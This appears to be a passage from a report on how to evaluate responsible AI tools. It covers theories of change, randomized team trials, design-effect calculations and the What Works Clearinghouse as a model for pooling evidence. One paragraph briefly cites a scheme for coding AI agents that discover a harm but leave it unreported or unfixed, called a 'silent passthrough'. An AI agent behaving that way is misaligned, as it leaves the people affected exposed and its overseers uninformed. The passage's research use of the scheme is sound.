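Several of these disputes are about facts, so supporters and opponents of friction could accept the same results. Researchers could find out how many teams abandon a tool because of a compulsory question, whether the teams that keep using it make different choices, and whether anyone still reads the answers after a year.

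Other disputes are about whom a tool should serve, and measuring developers' time more accurately won't resolve them. Suppose a developer spends two hours writing a section of a model card that never helps another developer but lets a campaign group discover that the model fails for deaf users. Judged by workflow fit, the section is a waste of two hours, even though it may be the only part worth reading for the campaign group.

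Deng and colleagues describe a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues in which a representative sample of the US public gave transparency, accountability and privacy higher priority than AI practitioners did. A toolmaker who consults only practitioners, however many, will therefore tend to build for priorities that differ from the public's.

Some claims that sound factual contain such a choice. "Developers have only an hour for this" may be true, but a manager set that limit, and a toolmaker who treats it as fixed is accepting the manager's decision. Defining effectiveness involves a similar choice. A company might call a toolkit effective because it prevented a lawsuit, while applicants rejected by the company's model would judge the toolkit by whether it gave them a fair chance. Berman and colleagues suggest that people affected by a system should help decide what counts as effective, and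 even help run the evaluation, but they don't specify how to arrange this.

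## Designing a test of a tool's effect on development

Before testing whether a tool works, an evaluator has to state what it should change and how. Berman and colleagues recommend writing this down as a theory of change, a chain of cause-and-effect claims linking use of the tool to the result its makers want. Evaluators can then test each claim separately, and if the tool fails, they will know which claim did not hold.

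### A theory of change for dataset documentation

Berman and colleagues use the example of a protocol for documenting datasets, much like a datasheet. One possible goal is that people train models only on data that suits the task. This requires dataset creators to record the relevant facts and later users to read them before choosing the data. If both happen, people should train models on unsuitable data less often.

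| Claim | Possible measure | Rival explanation | How time pressure could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators record the relevant facts | Score the documents against a fixed list and check some answers against the data | These creators already knew the subject well | Creators fill in the easy fields and leave the rest |
| Later users read them before choosing data | Compare when a user opens the document with when the data enters their code | Careful users would have asked about the data anyway | Users load the data first and read only if something breaks |
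| Unsuitable uses fall | Reviewers judge whether the data suits each task, without knowing who had the protocol | Better datasets became available | Users see the problem but have no time to find other data |

A measure for the first claim already exists. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) introduces a scoring sheet and applies it to the documentation of 100 popular datasets. The documentation contained plenty of information about how to use the data, but very little about how people had produced it or would maintain it. The sheet scores completeness, so an evaluator would still have to check whether the answers are true.

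Writing out the chain also shows how much improving workflow fit could help. Suppose creators record a dataset's main flaw 60% of the time, half of later users read the document, and 40% of those who read about the flaw choose other data. The protocol then prevents 12% of unsuitable uses (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4). A quicker template that led creators to record the flaw 90% of the time would prevent 18%. But if its designers saved time by cutting the question about flaws, it would prevent none, and it might still score higher than the original in a usability test.

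### Three designs

In a laboratory experiment, researchers randomly assign individuals to do a set task with or without the tool. Random assignment balances expertise and enthusiasm between the groups, apart from chance differences, so researchers can be fairly sure that the tool caused any large difference in results. Most existing comparisons of responsible AI tools are laboratory experiments. Their weakness is external validity, because participants have no release deadline to meet or manager to persuade.

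A team trial randomly assigns whole teams to have the tool or not, then lets them do their own work for several months. Random assignment keeps much of the causal certainty, while the teams face real deadlines and work with real colleagues. Researchers have to assign teams rather than individuals because teammates share code and talk to each other, so the tool would soon affect developers who weren't given it.

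Companies that agree to a trial may still be unusual. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* suggests that some AI tools for anticipating harms may work better for developers who already care about the subject. If so, a trial among volunteers would overstate the tool's effect on everyone else.

The third design is long observation at several sites, where researchers follow teams but don't decide who gets the tool. With well-chosen sites, this design has the best external validity and can reveal slow changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), an example from outside responsible AI, follows a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with use, and the company neared its target only after ten months. A one-month trial would have missed most of this growth. But developers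 chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the researchers could not determine the exact size of the effect.

Berman and colleagues suggest a more modest aim for studies like this. Researchers can record a factor such as a company's attitude to risk as a possible sign of where a tool is likely to work, rather than try to remove its influence. This is a sensible way to choose sites for a later trial, but it can't replace the trial. The team trial is the best of the three designs for finding out whether a tool changes development, but it is also the hardest to run.

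One difficulty is that many toolmakers release new versions continually, so the tool may change during the trial. If a new version arrives in the third month, the results combine the effects of two versions. Researchers can freeze the version and risk testing something out of date, or treat updates as part of the tool and record when each team installs them.

A developer who moves from a team with the protocol to one without it may keep using it, which narrows the difference between the groups. Researchers can analyze developers by the team they started in. This preserves the random assignment but makes the tool look somewhat less effective than it is. A new coding agent that reaches every team at once is less of a problem for the comparison, although the result may then apply only to teams that use such an agent. Berman and colleagues point out that education researchers run trials despite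 pupils changing classes, teachers' strikes and school closures.

### The closest field trials so far

Companies sometimes allow experiments on developers' tools. *Echoes of AI* (2025) cites a six-week controlled experiment at ANZ Bank, in which about 100 people did Python programming tasks to test an AI assistant. Six searches of the preprint site arXiv turned up no field trial of a responsible AI tool from 2025 or 2026, though one may have appeared elsewhere, or a company may have kept its results private. Deng and colleagues, who found hardly any controlled experiments in their review, urge researchers to start field-testing tools instead of cataloging the same problems again.

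The nearest precedent is an older study, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), a randomized field experiment with about 400 engineers. Most were taking a university machine learning course, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Each engineer built an algorithm to predict people's math skills from the kind of information found on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people whose real test scores the researchers knew.

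One group received training data that represented the population badly, as real data often does. A second received data without this flaw. A third received the flawed data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased. A fourth received the same data and reminder, plus a simple, jargon-free paper on how to correct the flaw.

Better data reduced bias. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the paper reduced bias, but most of those who had it did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder. The paper was already easy to read, so simplifying guidance may not be enough to get people to apply it correctly.

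The experiment also offers a good outcome measure. Cowgill and colleagues compared each algorithm's predictions for pairs of people who were identical except for gender. Evaluators of fairness toolkits could run the same test on a team's finished model, which would show more than asking the team whether it had thought about fairness. But the engineers in the experiment worked alone on one assignment, with no product to release, and the researchers had to guard against students in different groups sharing answers.

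When a company won't assign a tool at random, researchers can use difference-in-differences, as Liang and colleagues did with the model cards they added to Hugging Face. Researchers subtract the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that got the tool, assuming that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without it. But Liang and colleagues measured downloads, which would not test any of the three claims in the documentation chain.

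### A trial with 24 teams

Suppose several companies together provide 24 teams of five developers. Researchers pick 12 teams at random to use the documentation protocol, and the other 12 work as usual. Some weeks later, every developer receives a dataset for a new task. The researchers have planted a fault in it. As in the hiring example, the "qualified" column records the opinions of past managers. Teams with the protocol get a completed document that mentions this. The others can find out by asking the department that supplied the data. Because the researchers wrote the document, the experiment tests only the second and third claims in the chain.

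Each developer needs a separate task, because if a team of five shared one, the first person to fix the planted fault would leave the other four with nothing to fix. Someone outside the teams also has to keep a list of the planted faults so that none of them affects a real applicant.

A realistic fault for the test should leave the model looking normal, because biased data often produces the result people expect. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (2025) describes a randomized test of job candidates, designed to estimate how many spot a coding error only when it produces an unexpected result.

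The outcome is whether each developer acts on the fault, so the trial has to define "acts". *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) has a useful scheme for coding the behavior of AI agents, which separates discovering a harm from trying to fix it, arguing that somebody else should fix it, and arguing that it doesn't need fixing. An agent that discovers the harm but does none of the three is called a "silent passthrough". In the trial, action could mean fixing the fault or reporting it to someone who can stop the release. The other responses are worth recording too. If the protocol helped many more developers discover the fault but no more of them acted, the obstacle would probably be a lack of authority or time, which a clearer document would not fix.

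The trial has 120 developers, but teammates tend to behave alike because they share a manager and habits. The within-team correlation measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). The design effect is the factor by which this similarity inflates the uncertainty, measured as variance. For teams of five and a correlation of 0.2, it is:

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8

Dividing 120 by 1.8 gives about 67, so the 120 developers provide as much information as 67 who worked separately.

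Allowing for the teams can change the conclusion. Suppose 30 of the 60 developers with the protocol act on the fault (50%), compared with 18 of the 60 without it (30%). If researchers ignored the teams, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 37 percentage points, and they would report that the protocol works. Allowing for the teams widens the interval to about −3 to 43, so the protocol might have had no effect.

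Adding people to each team helps less than adding teams. Twelve teams of ten also contain 120 developers, but their design effect is 2.8, so they provide only about as much information as 43 independent developers. For an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 50%, the trial would need about 66 teams of five. Few companies could supply that many, so researchers would probably have to recruit from several, which would also improve external validity. The correlation of 0.2 is a guess. At 0.05, the original 120 developers would provide as much information as 100 independent ones, so it would be sensible to estimate the correlation in a pilot before recruiting.

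### Recording fit in the same trial

Researchers can measure workflow fit in the trial with little extra work by recording the minutes each team needs to get a first result on its own data, the minutes it spends on the protocol per release, and the share of teams still using it after six months.

Evaluators should take the times from a clock or software logs, not from memory. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or banned AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 developers. The developers estimated afterward that the tools had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with them. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people probably still misjudge how long their work takes. Software logs don't record meetings, so developers could also keep a brief diary around each release.

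With only 12 teams using the protocol, the share still using it at six months will be a rough estimate. If nine teams still use it, the share is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 95%.

The main comparison has to include all 12 teams, whether or not they continued with the protocol. Any difference between the nine teams that continued and the three that gave up might not be due to the protocol, because a conscientious manager might both keep it going and insist on fixing faults.

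The same problem would affect a comparison between teams that found a tool convenient and teams that didn't, so researchers testing whether good fit makes a tool more effective would have to vary the fit themselves. They could give one group of teams the protocol inside their usual software, a second the same questions in a separate document, and a third nothing. If teams used the built-in version for longer but no more of their developers acted on the fault, better fit would have increased adoption without increasing effectiveness. With 24 teams, each group would have only eight, so this trial would need to be larger still.

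### Who decides what counts as effective

Whoever chooses the planted fault has a lot of influence over the result. Developers might choose missing values, which they know how to repair, while rejected applicants might care much more about the managers' ratings. A panel that includes job applicants could choose the faults and decide which responses are good enough. The researchers could publish those choices before the test on the Open Science Framework, a public site for registering study plans, so that nobody could switch to a more flattering outcome later.

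The panel would also need people who know the work. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026), a set of case studies in organizations, concludes that outside analysts may know what a remedy should achieve but not whether it is feasible. For example, applicants could reasonably reject the managers' ratings as labels, and the teams could explain whether any better labels exist.

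A toolmaker should not evaluate the results of its own trial, and hiring outside evaluators only partly solves the problem. Deng and colleagues note that the company still chooses what those evaluators study and controls the terms. Berman and colleagues point to the World Bank's funds for evaluating development projects as one model for paying for evaluations.

A single agreed measure can also mislead. Critics of learning outcomes in education argue that these outcomes may measure test-taking skill rather than learning. Developers who expected planted faults could similarly get better at finding them without improving at anything else. Berman and colleagues therefore suggest looking for changes that nobody predicted, including bad ones. For example, teams might avoid collecting data on small groups because documenting it takes too long.

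### The What Works Clearinghouse

A company would learn little from one trial about other tools or other kinds of company. Berman and colleagues look to the US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse as a model for collecting and comparing evaluations. Its reviewers judge studies of curricula and teaching programs against published standards and make the results public, so that schools can see how good the evidence is. Berman and colleagues particularly like its emphasis on detailed documentation. With enough detail about a trial's participants and setting, a company could judge whether the result is likely to apply to its own teams.

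The clearinghouse also shows how hard it is to set the standard. Education Next's *Imagine There's No Politics* mentions its nickname, "the nothing works clearinghouse". In *One of the biggest challenges for evidence-informed education*, the education blogger Pedro (2026) compares getting a program into its database to winning a Nobel Prize. He also describes a comparison of ten US clearinghouses, which did not all use the same studies or reach the same conclusions. Strict standards don't guarantee influence either. Tyler and Drew, in *The most important lesson from 20 years of federally funded educational RCTs*, credit the institute with raising the quality of education research. But they recall that when a research society asked its members in early 2025 for examples of real impact on schools, examples were lacking.

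The society was asking because the institute was under threat. In February 2025, Education Week's *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts* reported that the government had canceled the clearinghouse's contract, citing people familiar with the contracts. The Government Accountability Office's *Institute of Education Sciences*, published on December 1, 2026, states that the department eliminated 170 of the institute's 192 staff and ended 108 contracts. The institute has since hired at least nine people, most of them former employees, but has no strategic plan.

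The clearinghouse still operates on a smaller scale. It completed 271 study reviews between October 2025 and early February 2026, according to Education Research Report's *What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) new study reviews* (2026). In February, an adviser's report recommended narrowing its work to practice guides and other tools for educators. Chalkbeat's *U.S. Department of Education releases vision for reshaping federal research* (2026) noted that the department did not commit to this. The Education Next review warns that such guides could cover only a modest number of topics if they required compelling evidence, and would be little better than gut feeling if they didn't.

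A clearinghouse for responsible AI tools that admitted only randomized trials in working teams would have almost nothing to list when it opened. It could start instead as a public register that records each evaluation's design, participants, setting and software version, and grades the strength of the evidence. The cuts of 2025 are also a good reason not to depend on a single government for funding.
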